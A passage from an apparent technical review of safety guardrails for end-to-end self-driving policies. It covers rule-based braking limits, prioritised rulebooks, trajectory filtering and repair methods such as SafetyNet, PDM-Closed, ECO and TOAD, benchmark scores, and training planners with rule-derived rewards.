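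RSS is attractive because it comes with a proof. If a safe gap shrinks to the minimum, the rear car must brake after its response time, and the minimum is defined to be long enough for that braking to prevent a collision. Either the gap becomes safe again or the car stops, and the same reasoning applies the next time the gap shrinks to the minimum. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised the model for cars following one another and used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that they do not collide.

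These formulas assume limits on how other road users behave, so 23.75 metres may be too little if the car in front hits something and decelerates at far more than 8 m/s². Assuming that it could stop instantly would raise the requirement to 30 metres, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that assumption because normal traffic couldn't flow under it.

### A red light, from metres to brake pressure

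The red-light rule rearranges the braking rule $v^2 \le 2ad$ to find the highest speed from which the car can still stop:

$$v_{\text{stop}} = \sqrt{2\,a_{\text{brake}}\,d}$$

With the stop line 20 metres away and braking of 4 m/s², this is $\sqrt{160}$, or about 12.6 m/s. The guard then turns the difference between this speed and the car's actual speed into a limit on $u$:

$$g_{\text{red}} = \text{clip}\left(\frac{v_{\text{stop}} - v_{\text{ego}}}{v_{\text{comfort}}},\, -1,\, 1\right)$$

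The clip keeps the result between full brake and full throttle. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues give no value for $v_{\text{comfort}}$, so assume it is 5 m/s. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s and the policy, having missed the light, proposes a throttle of 0.3. The limit is (12.65 − 15)/5, or −0.47, so the guard replaces light throttle with braking at nearly half strength. At 12 m/s the limit would be 0.13, which lets the car keep rolling but cuts the proposed throttle by more than half.

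The value of $v_{\text{comfort}}$ makes a large difference. At 2 m/s, the car travelling at 15 m/s would get full braking. Stopping from that speed in 20 metres takes 5.6 m/s². If half braking delivers less, the car has to rely on the limit tightening as it approaches the line, and may still overrun the line. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues contrast their physical limits with tuned thresholds. That is fair for $v_{\text{stop}}$, but converting a speed to a pedal position still involves a tuned number. The guard also weights the limit by its confidence that the light is red, so an uncertain detection produces a milder restriction. This avoids hard braking for lights that aren't there, but the car may not stop for a real red light that the network detects with low confidence.

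The pedestrian and speed-limit rules follow the same template with different distances and speeds. The steering rule uses the bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels as a single wheel. Sideways acceleration grows with the square of speed, so doubling the speed cuts the permitted steering to a quarter, but never below a fixed minimum.

### What the guard changed in simulation

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard in the driving simulator CARLA, mainly on Fail2Drive, a benchmark of 100 pairs of short routes with rare hazards. Both routes in a pair have the same hazard on the same road, but one uses familiar objects and layouts and the other uses unfamiliar ones. They also tested it on Bench2Drive, a more general benchmark on which the policy already does very well. The success rate is the percentage of routes the car completes cleanly, and the driving score measures progress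 along the route, reduced for each infraction.

| Test | Success rate, policy alone | With guard | Driving score, policy alone | With guard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fail2Drive, unfamiliar | 70.7% | 81.3% | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Fail2Drive, familiar | 93.3% | 92.3% | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| Bench2Drive | 99.0% | 94.8% | 94.5 | 89 |

The headline gain of 15% is relative (10.6 percentage points in absolute terms) and applies only to the unfamiliar routes, which are also the only routes where the driving score held steady. On Bench2Drive, the failure rate rose from 1% to more than 5%.

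Collisions fell in every category. Pedestrian collisions dropped from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, which is the "up to 53%" reduction in the paper's summary. With 100 routes and three repetitions, that would be 19 runs against 9, so the exact percentage means little. Collisions with fixed objects fell from 15.0% to 7.7%, a more reliable result, and collisions with vehicles fell from 4.7% to 3.3%. In one case, the policy accelerated towards a wall painted to look like open road, and the guard braked.

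However, the share of routes with infractions for driving too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that the driving score is flawed because it penalizes a cautious stop much like a crash. Their criticism of the metric is reasonable, but a robotaxi that stops and never moves again has also failed, and it can create a new hazard for the traffic behind it.

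Two gaps in the experiment make it hard to tell what caused the gain. First, the unguarded policy's Fail2Drive figures come from the benchmark's public leaderboard, while the team ran the guarded version. Both used the same weights and protocol, but this is a weaker comparison than running them side by side. Second, the team didn't switch the rules off one at a time or compare the guard with a policy that simply drives more slowly. Almost all of the guard's interventions slow the car, so some of the benefit may come from lower speed rather than from the particular rules.

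The losses on familiar routes suggest that the margins are too wide when the policy is competent. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) proposes making a safety filter stricter when the policy is less confident. In preliminary tests with small race cars, the adaptive filter matched the lap times of the most permissive fixed filter in the conditions it was designed for, and matched the safety of the strictest one in other conditions. Its weakness is that it would be least strict in cases like the dark trailer described earlier, where the policy would be confident but wrong.

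### When the rules disagree

If several of the guard's rules apply at once, the guard enforces the strictest limit. An allowed value of $u$ always exists, because full braking satisfies all four limits on $u$. This works only because none of the five rules requires the car to make progress.

Tesla's standard argument against explicit rules uses the example of a car on a two-way road with a large puddle in its lane. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026), who leads Tesla's AI team, points out that one rule would keep the car out of the oncoming lane and another would keep it out of puddles. Adding a check for oncoming cars isn't enough, because the lane may look empty only because the car can't see far enough. In this scene the view is clear and the lane is empty, so the sensible choice is to go around the puddle. Elluswamy concludes that the car has to consider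 the whole scene rather than apply independent rules. In a post on X quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy calls such choices "mini-trolley problems" and argues that networks learn people's values from human driving data.

This is a good objection to a list of absolute prohibitions. If both rules were hard limits, the car would have to stop in front of the puddle and stay there. Years before Tesla made the argument, *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) described a method that avoids this problem, used at the self-driving company nuTonomy. In a rulebook, each rule is a function that scores how badly an outcome violates it, with zero for full compliance. A speed-limit rule might multiply the seconds spent above the limit by the greatest excess. The rules also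 have an order of priority. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a higher-priority rule that it violates less. No outcome is forbidden outright, so the car always has a least bad option.

Suppose an engineer ranks four rules for the puddle, from most to least important, and scores each violation as 0 or 1.

| Rule, in order of priority | Drive through | Go around | Stop |
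| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Don't risk a collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Don't get stuck | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Avoid deep water | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in the lane | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All three options tie on the collision rule. The next rule eliminates stopping and the one after that eliminates driving through, so the car goes around, even though going around breaks the lowest-ranked rule. If a bend hides the oncoming lane and the collision rule treats the hidden stretch as possibly occupied, going around scores 1 on the most important rule and is eliminated immediately. The car then drives through the water, preferably slowly. Ranked rules can therefore handle the dependence on visibility that Elluswamy describes.

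Engineers still have to make a value judgement when they rank the rules. If they rank lane-keeping above avoiding deep water, the car drives through the water even when the other lane is visibly empty. Censi and colleagues showed the same effect when planning a path around a parked vehicle. The planner crossed the lane boundary to leave more room when clearance was ranked first, but stayed in the lane and passed close to the vehicle when lane-keeping was ranked first.

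Strict ranking also makes the smallest violation of a higher rule outweigh any violation of a lower one, so a film of water would send the car into the oncoming lane. Engineers can fix this by counting only water deeper than, say, 10 centimetres, but then part of the judgement lies in choosing the threshold. Censi and colleagues suggest learning such thresholds from driving data while keeping hand-written safety rules at the top. Their proposal is much closer to Elluswamy's position than people usually assume when they contrast rules with learning. A guardrail could go further and enforce only the collision rule, leaving the policy to choose between the puddle and the oncoming lane.

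### Who sets the order, and can a car compute it?

The ranking of rules can also determine which collision a car has when it cannot avoid one. In another test, Censi and colleagues made the planner respond as if two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s with braking limited to 3.5 m/s², so it could not stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down and would hit the other vehicle less hard. When the rulebook ranked collisions that would be the car's own fault as worse, the planner stayed in its lane, where the impact would be harder. Censi and colleagues think that regulators, not engineers, should settle priorities like this after public debate.

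The right ranking of rules can also depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for ranked driving rules, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, for which making progress may matter more than keeping to the correct side of the road. In 2019, nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules for a limited operating area. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including one against scaring farm animals.

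Searching all possible trajectories for the best one takes much longer than ranking three options. The obvious method optimises the most important rule, fixes that result, and moves on to the next. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues tested this method with 12 rules in 1,750 simulated scenarios in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026). The method found no feasible plan in 51.3% of the scenarios and took an average of 4.9 seconds in the rest. Their alternative assigns each violation to one of a small number of levels and combines the levels into one number, with the most important rule in the leading digits, so that a single search can minimise them all. It took 0.38 seconds on average, which is still too slow for a planner that must produce a new trajectory ten times a second.

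Weighting the rules takes less computing time than enforcing a strict order of priority, but it doesn't guarantee that order. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a research controller built at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics. It groups nine kinds of rule into four tiers and gives violations in the higher tiers much larger penalties. The median computing time was 28 milliseconds, and the controller logs which limits it relaxed and by how much, so an engineer can trace a decision afterwards. But a large enough gain in comfort can outweigh a small safety violation, and the controller relaxed its collision limit in 2.5% of time steps. It also puts following distance in the lowest tier, with efficiency, whereas Patiño Idarraga and colleagues built their most important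 safety rule around it.

A car also needs several complete trajectories to rank before it can use a rulebook to decide to go around a puddle. The guard built by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues receives one command at a time, so when the policy steered into the oncoming lane in one of their tests, the guard could only stop the car and wait for the timeout.

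## Filtering, rescoring and repairing candidate trajectories

A guardrail that receives several complete trajectories can follow each one a few seconds into the future and compare the outcomes, so it can choose to go around an obstacle instead of only stopping in front of it. Most published designs use some version of the same procedure, which they repeat several times a second:

1. Generate candidate trajectories, from the policy, from a simple rule-based generator or from both.
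2. Predict where other road users will be at each moment over the next few seconds.
3. Simulate the car driving each candidate, including the errors its controller makes in tracking a path.
4. Discard every candidate that breaks a hard limit, for example by overlapping another vehicle's predicted position.
5. Score the remaining candidates for progress, safety margin and comfort, and drive the best one.
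6. If none remains, drive a fallback, usually hard braking in the lane.

### SafetyNet in San Francisco

An early version of this procedure controlled a real car in city traffic. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes a rule-based layer that Level 5, a self-driving division of Toyota's Woven Planet, placed after a planning network trained on 300 hours of expert driving. The network takes tracked objects, a detailed map and signal states as input instead of camera images, so it is a learned planner but not a full end-to-end policy. The layer would work the same way with any policy that supplies a trajectory and a scene description.

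The layer checks the network's trajectory in three ways. It compares acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), curvature and steering with limits from tests of the real vehicle. It checks whether the car would run a stop sign or red light, ignore right of way or leave the road. It also checks whether the car would overlap another road user's predicted position, or leave too little distance or time to avoid them.

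If the trajectory passes, the car drives it unchanged. Otherwise a generator produces candidates aligned with the lane, which hold speed, keep a distance from the vehicle ahead or make an emergency stop. These go through the same checks, and the layer picks the surviving candidate $\tau^i$ that is closest to the rejected trajectory $\bar{\tau}$:

$$\tau = \arg\min_{\tau^i} \|\bar{\tau} - \tau^i\|_2$$

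Choosing the acceptable trajectory closest to the network's plan changes that plan as little as possible. But when the plan is bad, the closest acceptable trajectory may be only just acceptable.

Vitelli and colleagues tested the system in simulation on 80 hours of recorded driving that the network had not seen. Other vehicles could brake to avoid the car but otherwise kept to their recorded paths.

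| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Network alone | With the rule-based layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Passive driving (well behind the human driver's pace) | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The network often cut corners and sometimes treated a bus as if it were the size of a car. The layer caught most such errors but increased passive driving by 29.5%. Collisions stayed close to zero even when the team trained the network on less than 50 hours of data. Vitelli and colleagues take this as a sign that developers can safely deploy immature planners. But the fallback generator does more of the driving when the network is worse, so this result partly reflects the quality of the generator.

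The car drove a little over 150 miles on public roads in San Francisco with safety drivers on board, and the layer was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. That figure includes both necessary and unnecessary interventions. At the simulated collision rate, fewer than one collision would be expected over that distance, so the drive was too short to confirm the rate.

The 95% reduction covers only collisions caused by planning errors. The layer and the network used the same list of objects, and the simulator treated the recorded list as the truth, so the test could not reveal perception errors that would make both fail.

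### Fifteen simple proposals against the learned planners

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) showed how well the procedure can work without a neural network. Its planner, PDM-Closed, finds the centreline of the route on a map and generates 15 proposals along it. These combine five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three sideways positions (on the centreline, or 1 metre to either side). A standard car-following formula from traffic research sets the acceleration, so each proposal slows down behind a vehicle ahead.

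PDM-Closed predicts that other road users will keep their present speed and direction. It simulates four seconds of each proposed trajectory, scores the results and follows the best one. If even the best trajectory leads to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

Dauner and colleagues tested it on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving, in 1,118 scenarios known as Val14. With other cars reacting to it, PDM-Closed scored 92 out of 100. The best learned planner in the comparison scored 72, and the car-following formula alone, with one target speed and no scoring, scored 77. Most of the advantage over learning therefore came from generating alternatives and ranking them. Removing the sideways offsets cost 3 points, removing the range of speeds cost 4, and removing the predictions cost 6. A version with a small learned addition won the 2023 nuPlan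 challenge against 24 other teams. (The learned part changed only the plan beyond two seconds, which the simulated controller ignored.)

Learned planners have since caught up. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, brings together recent nuPlan results and adds new rule-based planners. These are the scores with reacting traffic, on Val14 and on a harder set called Test14-hard:

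| Planner | Method | Val14 | Test14-hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.1 | 75.2 |
| Best of Look's planners | Rules | 90.4 | 79.3 |
| CaRL | Learned | 90.6 | not given |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 82.8 | 69.2 |
| Diffusion Planner with refinement | Learned, then rules | 92.9 | 82.0 |

Test14-hard makes PDM-Closed look worse than it is, because its designers selected scenarios on which PDM-Closed fails. *RAD-LAD* (2026) reports that a rule-based planner that, unlike PDM-Closed, can change lanes reaches 80.5 on Test14-hard and also beats PDM-Closed on Val14. *MISTY* (2026), which generates candidates with a network and ranks them with a score modelled on PDM-Closed's, reaches 82.2 on Test14-hard.

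The 2023 finding that rule-based planners outperform learned ones is therefore out of date, but the ranking procedure is still useful. Adding rule-based refinement to Diffusion Planner raised its score by 10 points on the ordinary set and nearly 13 on the hard set.

All these planners received the true positions of every object and a detailed map. A guardrail must rely on imperfect perception, so Look's experiment in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real drives as photorealistic scenes and adds other cars, is more informative. Look kept the perception part of UniAD, the modular research network described earlier, and replaced its learned planner with each of 16 textbook planners in turn. Nine of them scored higher than the original, and the best raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100.

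UniAD's own planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the best textbook planner completed the route using the same perception network, so perception was good enough to avoid those crashes. This is fairly direct evidence that a checker can prevent some accidents using only the policy's auxiliary outputs. The other 151 runs are harder to interpret because either perception or the textbook planner may have failed.

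### Scoring three candidates

Researchers have reused PDM-Closed's scoring function to evaluate end-to-end policies. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark in which a policy sees real sensor data and proposes one four-second trajectory. The simulator then drives that trajectory while other road users repeat their recorded movements. Its score for each scene is

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

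$NC$ is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 0 if it hits a road user. $DAC$ is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 otherwise. $EP$ measures progress as a fraction of what PDM-Closed achieves in the same scene. $TTC$ is 1 if, at every moment, the car could hold its speed and direction for a set time without colliding, and 0 otherwise. $C$ is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within comfortable limits.

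Suppose a van has stopped in the car's lane while another car approaches from the opposite direction, and the policy offers three trajectories.

| Candidate | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | C | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swing wide, with two wheels on the pavement | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pass the van just ahead of the oncoming car | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Slow down and wait behind the van | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |

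The first candidate has the highest weighted average, 1, but its drivable-area term is zero, which makes its final score zero. Waiting scores higher than passing because meeting the time-to-collision limit counts as much as making all the available progress. If the oncoming car were further away, passing would also meet that limit and score 0.96, so the self-driving car would pass.

The multipliers work like hard limits, but they don't distinguish between violations. If every candidate hits a road user, all of them score zero, whether the impact is a light touch or a head-on crash. A planner then needs a separate emergency rule, like the one in PDM-Closed, or a ranking of violations, like the rulebooks described earlier. The weights can also favor excessive caution. In this scene, a car that never moves would score 7/12, or 0.58, which is higher than the score of the car that squeezes past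 the van.

The second version of NAVSIM adds two multipliers, one for driving in the correct direction and one for obeying traffic lights. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), it also adds lane-keeping and two comfort measures, each with a weight of 2.

NAVSIM can calculate collisions from a recording of what happened next, but a car on the road has to predict what will happen. Many end-to-end planners therefore include a scorer, a network that learns to estimate such scores from sensor data. The collision term is then no longer a hard limit, because a learned scorer can give a high score to a trajectory that leads to a collision. A rule-based check on perceived objects makes this mistake only when perception or prediction is wrong.

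### Repairing a trajectory instead of rejecting it

A policy sometimes selects the right manoeuvre but outputs a poor trajectory for it. Rejecting the trajectory also discards the manoeuvre, so some designs alter the trajectory's shape instead. This extends the correction of single commands, covered in the previous section, to several seconds of driving.

FusionAssurance does this in the controller. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhance Planning with Physics-informed Safety Controller for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, start with a network that turns camera and lidar data into waypoints and a map of obstacles. Their controller uses model predictive control, which means that it simulates a short sequence of steering and acceleration commands, finds the sequence with the lowest cost and repeats the calculation as the car moves. Deviating from the waypoints adds to the cost, and so does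 coming close to an obstacle. For each obstacle, the controller adds a penalty of

$$\frac{K_o}{\Delta x^2/a^2 + \Delta y^2/b^2}$$

Here $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the distances along and across the obstacle, $a$ and $b$ reflect its length and width, and $K_o$ is larger for pedestrians and cyclists. Halving the distance to an obstacle quadruples its penalty, so the path with the lowest total penalty bends away from it. The controller also follows the network less closely at junctions. If the network's estimate that the car is on an ordinary stretch of road falls from 1 to 0, the obstacle penalty triples and the weight on following the waypoints drops to a third.

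In one test, FusionAssurance steered around a vehicle 3.5 metres away, although the network's first waypoint lay beyond it, 4 metres ahead. A simpler safety controller that checked for obstacles only along the planned path would have failed to detect the vehicle and hit it. On 42 routes in the CARLA simulator, the driving score was 81.4 with a conventional controller, 82.6 with model predictive control and 90.7 with the obstacle penalties added. With a cruder method of processing the lidar data, the complete controller gained only about 2 points, so the repair depends heavily on good perception.

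The obstacle penalties are soft constraints, so a large enough reduction in other terms of the objective can outweigh them, as with the weighted rules in Torc Robotics' controller. FusionAssurance completed almost every route but committed more infractions than TransFuser++, a more cautious policy that finished 92% of the distance and had nearly the same driving score.

### Keeping the destination and redrawing the path

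Endpoint-constrained optimisation (ECO) makes a much narrower repair. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) found that errors cluster in the middle of a planned trajectory. For VaVAM, an end-to-end policy built on a video-generating network, 1.2% of first waypoints overlapped another road user, compared with 8.2% of waypoints at 2.5 seconds and 3.5% of endpoints.

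ECO therefore keeps the last waypoint, fixes the start to the car's current and recent positions, and redraws everything in between:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; 3\,S + 8\,C + 0.05\,D$$

$S$ penalises abrupt changes in speed or heading, $C$ penalises sharp turns and $D$ penalises moving away from the original waypoints. $D$ has a small weight, so the optimiser can move the waypoints quite freely. The optimiser takes a median of 20.7 milliseconds on an ordinary processor and needs no training, map or object list.

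On HUGSIM, ECO raised VaVAM's driving score from 18.1 to 31.0. The comfort score rose from 14 to 97 but the no-collision score only from 52 to 54, so the overall gain reflects smoother driving more than fewer collisions. ECO also improved the overall scores of LTF and VAD but worsened their collision scores.

The case for ECO is stronger in a second simulator, AlpaSim, which has no comfort score. With ECO, VaVAM's score rose from 11.0 to 24.5 and its at-fault collisions fell from 18.0% to 15.2% of scenes, although it left the road slightly more often. DiffusionDrive, another policy, left the road less often, and its at-fault collisions fell from 9.3% to 5.5% of scenes.

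ECO can't add a stop that the policy didn't plan. If the endpoint lies beyond a pedestrian, the optimiser produces a smoother path to the same endpoint without accounting for the pedestrian. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a separate safety layer may still be necessary. Their HUGSIM results are consistent with this limitation, as VaVAM improved by 36.2 points on easy scenes but by less than 3 on hard and extreme ones.

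### Searching for a better trajectory

TOAD, a method from the research laboratory Valeo.ai, can change the endpoint as well. It uses a learned scorer to guide a search for new trajectories, as Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, explain. The search starts from the policy's choice and generates 64 random variations of its acceleration and turning. It scores them, keeps the best eight, generates new variations around those and usually repeats this five times. For a command sequence $u$ and the policy's original sequence $u_{\text{base}}$, it maximises

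$$J(u) = \text{score}(u) - 0.5\,\|u - u_{\text{base}}\|^2 - 0.05\,C_{\text{comf}}(u)$$

The second term keeps the search near the policy's plan, where the scorer is more reliable, and the third penalises violations of comfort limits. If the scorer is already part of the policy, the search adds only 1.9 milliseconds. A separate scorer has to process the camera images itself, which takes about 100 milliseconds.

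On the second version of NAVSIM, TOAD improved all six policies tested. The weakest, iPad, rose from 34.7 to 49.8, and the strongest, DrivoR, rose from 54.6 to 56.3. PDM-Closed scores 56.6 there, but with perfect perception. Only reranking the existing candidates with the same scorer was less reliable. It raised iPad to 45.6 but lowered Hydra-MDP, a planner that learned to predict such scores, from 40.9 to 37.3. TOAD's search raised Hydra-MDP to 49.7.

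TOAD keeps the policy's original trajectory if the search finds nothing better, so the learned scorer never rates its output lower than the original. By the benchmark's own measure, however, TOAD made the result worse in 21–35% of scenes for the three policies examined, and much worse in 5–17%. Most of the losses were small reductions in progress, but the serious ones included leaving the road and getting too close to traffic.

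The search's results depend heavily on the scorer. When Xu and colleagues ran the search with a scorer trained on a fixed list of trajectories, DrivoR's score fell from 54.6 to 24.7. The scorer was accurate on that list, but the search found trajectories outside it that the scorer wrongly rated highly. Two safeguards brought the result back to 54.2. The search stopped early if the scorer's confidence dropped, and the car used a new trajectory only if the policy's own scorer also preferred it. A developer who plans to optimise against a scorer should therefore test it on the trajectories that the optimiser finds, because a scorer that ranks ordinary candidates well may still misjudge them.

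### When every candidate is wrong

None of PDM-Closed's proposals moves more than 1 metre from the centreline, which is too little to get around a car parked in the middle of the lane. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) tested PDM-Closed on interPlan, a set of rarer situations. The planner got past a parked car in only one of ten overtaking scenes, the one without oncoming traffic. Its overall score of 42% was still the best of any planner in the test.

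Candidates from a learned policy can all share a mistake, such as driving through a pedestrian the policy has missed. SafetyNet guards against this by adding an emergency stop to every set of candidates, which takes little extra computation but helps only if the checker detects the pedestrian.

### When other drivers react

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s and wants to merge 18 metres ahead of another car doing 15 m/s. If the checker predicts that the other car will hold its speed, it expects a collision after 3.6 seconds and rejects the merge. In practice, the other driver would probably see the car merging and slow down. Braking at a gentle 1 m/s² would match the speeds after five seconds, with 5.5 metres still between the cars. In heavy traffic, a checker that assumes other cars won't slow down may reject every gap and leave the car waiting indefinitely.

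Assuming that others will cooperate is dangerous in the opposite way, because some won't. Even predictions based on recent movement can fail suddenly. In one of SafetyNet's simulated failures, the car was already close to the lane divider when an oncoming vehicle abruptly changed speed, and the fallback trajectory left too little room. Look's best textbook planner did no better than UniAD's when other cars deliberately steered at it. In one such scene, UniAD accelerated away, while the textbook planner drove more slowly and was hit.

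Benchmarks can hide these problems. NAVSIM replays recorded traffic, which doesn't respond to the car. nuPlan can also simulate traffic that reacts, but Dauner and colleagues describe those simulated drivers as unrealistically passive. Even so, Diffusion Planner's Val14 score drops from 89.9 with replayed traffic to 82.8 when other cars react. *DriveMLP* (2026) suggests that planners trained to imitate recordings may learn patterns in how surrounding cars move that no longer hold once those cars react.

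### When the choice keeps changing

In the scene with the van, waiting scores 0.71, and passing scores either 0.96 or 0.54, depending on whether the oncoming car is just outside or just inside the time-to-collision limit. Slight fluctuations in that car's estimated distance can make the highest-scoring plan alternate between passing and waiting ten times a second. Each plan is reasonable by itself, but a car that switches between them may end up braking halfway into the oncoming lane.

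The second version of NAVSIM includes a measure that can detect this. *FPD-Drive* (2026) explains that the measure joins the plans from two neighbouring moments and applies comfort limits to the combined sequence. PDM-Closed does badly on it, scoring 36.0 and 29.7 in the benchmark's two stages, compared with 70.2 and 44.7 for DrivoR.

A common-sense remedy is to keep the previous trajectory unless a new one is better by a clear margin. The margin must not apply when the previous trajectory breaks a hard limit, or the car would react late to a new danger. ECO and TOAD both account for the car's recent motion, which smooths the change from one plan to the next but doesn't stop the planner from switching.

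### When the selection score is also the benchmark score

PDM-Closed chooses trajectories with a function that closely resembles nuPlan's own score, and it simulates them with the same controller settings as nuPlan. This naturally helps it score well, but it probably doesn't explain most of its success, because Look's best planner on Val14 uses a different cost function and comes within 2 points of PDM-Closed when traffic reacts. That comparison isn't fully independent, though, because Look tuned the planner's settings against the official score on separate scenarios.

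The larger danger is that optimising trajectories for a score can make them worse in ways the score doesn't measure. The first version of NAVSIM gives no weight to driving in the correct direction. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) built 42 pairs of trajectories that were nearly identical in every scored respect, but one in each pair drove the wrong way, for an average of 8.8 metres. The average difference in score was 0.00002.

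Trained planners show a milder form of the same problem. Further training against the NAVSIM score raised one version of the ReCogDrive policy from 0.863 to 0.905, but its compliance with driving direction fell from 0.980 to 0.967 and its planned heading became more than three times as jittery. Another policy, NoRD, improved on most measures, so the side effect isn't inevitable. When TOAD searched longer, its highest-scoring trajectories did better on the first version of the NAVSIM score but worse on the second, which checks driving direction. Including direction in the search objective removed that particular problem.

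Zhu and colleagues also changed how a closed-loop simulator turned planned trajectories into motion, and some of the gains from optimisation became losses. Developers therefore need to retest a selection method when they change the controller.

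## Building rules into training or enforcing them while driving

The scores in the previous section rank trajectories while the car is driving. Developers can also use such scores in training, so that the network proposes fewer bad trajectories. This adds little or no computation in the car, but the rule ends up in the network's parameters, where nobody can read it.

### Better examples, penalties and rewards

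Plain imitation teaches rules poorly. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *DriveDPO* that it fails to distinguish trajectories that look human from trajectories that are safe. A path 40 centimetres to the right of the human driver's counts as nearly perfect, even if it clips a parked car.

One remedy is to train on better examples. In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) varied each recorded human trajectory to produce thousands of alternatives, then simulated them in the recorded traffic. About 49% got full marks on the NAVSIM score and 34% got zero. As good examples for training their planner, DriveSTA, they kept only alternatives with a high total score and full marks for collisions, drivable area, time to collision, comfort and direction. They also used failed alternatives to train the part of the network that ranks candidates. Together, these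 examples cut the share of test scenes scoring zero from 2.19% to 1.86%.

The choice of filter matters. In *FIRE-Drive*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) kept any alternative whose total score beat the human driver's as an extra training example. The human drivers in NAVSIM score 94.8 out of 100 and lose points almost entirely on progress, so alternatives mostly beat them by getting further in the same four seconds. Training on these examples raised the planner's total score by 1.3 points but lowered its collision and time-to-collision scores, which recovered only after the team improved how the planner ranks its candidates.

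Developers can also add penalties to the training objective. DriveSafer, which also has a runtime part described below, penalises leaving the road, jerky motion and getting too close to others. Its collision penalty for a scene is

$$L_{\text{col}} = \frac{1}{TN}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max(0,\; d_{\text{col}} - d_{t,n})$$

where $d_{t,n}$ is the distance to road user $n$ at waypoint $t$ and $d_{\text{col}}$ is the distance below which the penalty starts. With eight waypoints and 20 road users, coming one metre too close to one pedestrian at one waypoint adds only 1/160. The developer has to choose a weight large enough for such an event to matter. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) describes a more targeted penalty, which pushes the network's output away from unsafe trajectories that lie close to the expert's.

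In reinforcement learning, the network tries out its own trajectories and receives a reward. *FlowR2A* (2026) builds its rewards from the NAVSIM score. One common method samples several trajectories for a scene and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

In the previous section's stopped-van example, mounting the pavement scored 0, squeezing past just ahead of the oncoming car scored 0.54 and waiting scored 0.71. The average is 0.42, so training makes both squeezing past and waiting more likely. Squeezing past becomes less likely only after the policy has stopped mounting the pavement, which raises the average to about 0.63. A reward that treats safety separately may avoid encouraging squeezing past in the meantime. *RefineDrive* (2026) compared a "safety-layered" reward with the plain score, starting from the same trained model, and found that the layered reward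 produced safer driving with no loss of average progress.

Whichever method developers use, the network learns to drive in the way the particular score rewards. *Driving on Registers* (2026), which introduced the planner DrivoR, reports that training on an additional, more aggressive trajectory improved results on the first version of NAVSIM but worsened them on the second, where the car often starts from a disturbed position and needs to recover carefully.

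### Hydra-MDP: learning to predict the rule scores

Distillation trains one model to reproduce the output of another. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hydra-MDP*, used human drivers and the rules behind the NAVSIM score as the "teachers", and won the NAVSIM challenge with the result. The method has four steps:

1. Sample 700,000 recorded trajectories and group them into 8,192 typical ones, each four seconds long.
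2. Simulate every typical trajectory in every training scene, using the true positions of other road users, and record separate marks for collisions, drivable area, time to collision, comfort and progress. With about 103,000 training frames, that is roughly 840 million simulated drives.
3. Train the network to predict those marks from camera and lidar data alone, and to favour trajectories close to the human driver's.
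4. In the car, combine the predictions and drive the trajectory with the lowest cost.

The cost is

$$-\big[w_1\log S_{\text{im}} + w_2\log S_{NC} + w_3\log S_{DAC} + w_4\log(5S_{TTC} + 2S_{C} + 5S_{EP})\big]$$

Each $S$ is a prediction between 0 and 1. $S_{\text{im}}$ is similarity to human driving, and the others are the terms of the NAVSIM score. Li and colleagues found the weights by trial, typically with $w_2$ between 0.1 and 1 and $w_4$ between 1 and 10.

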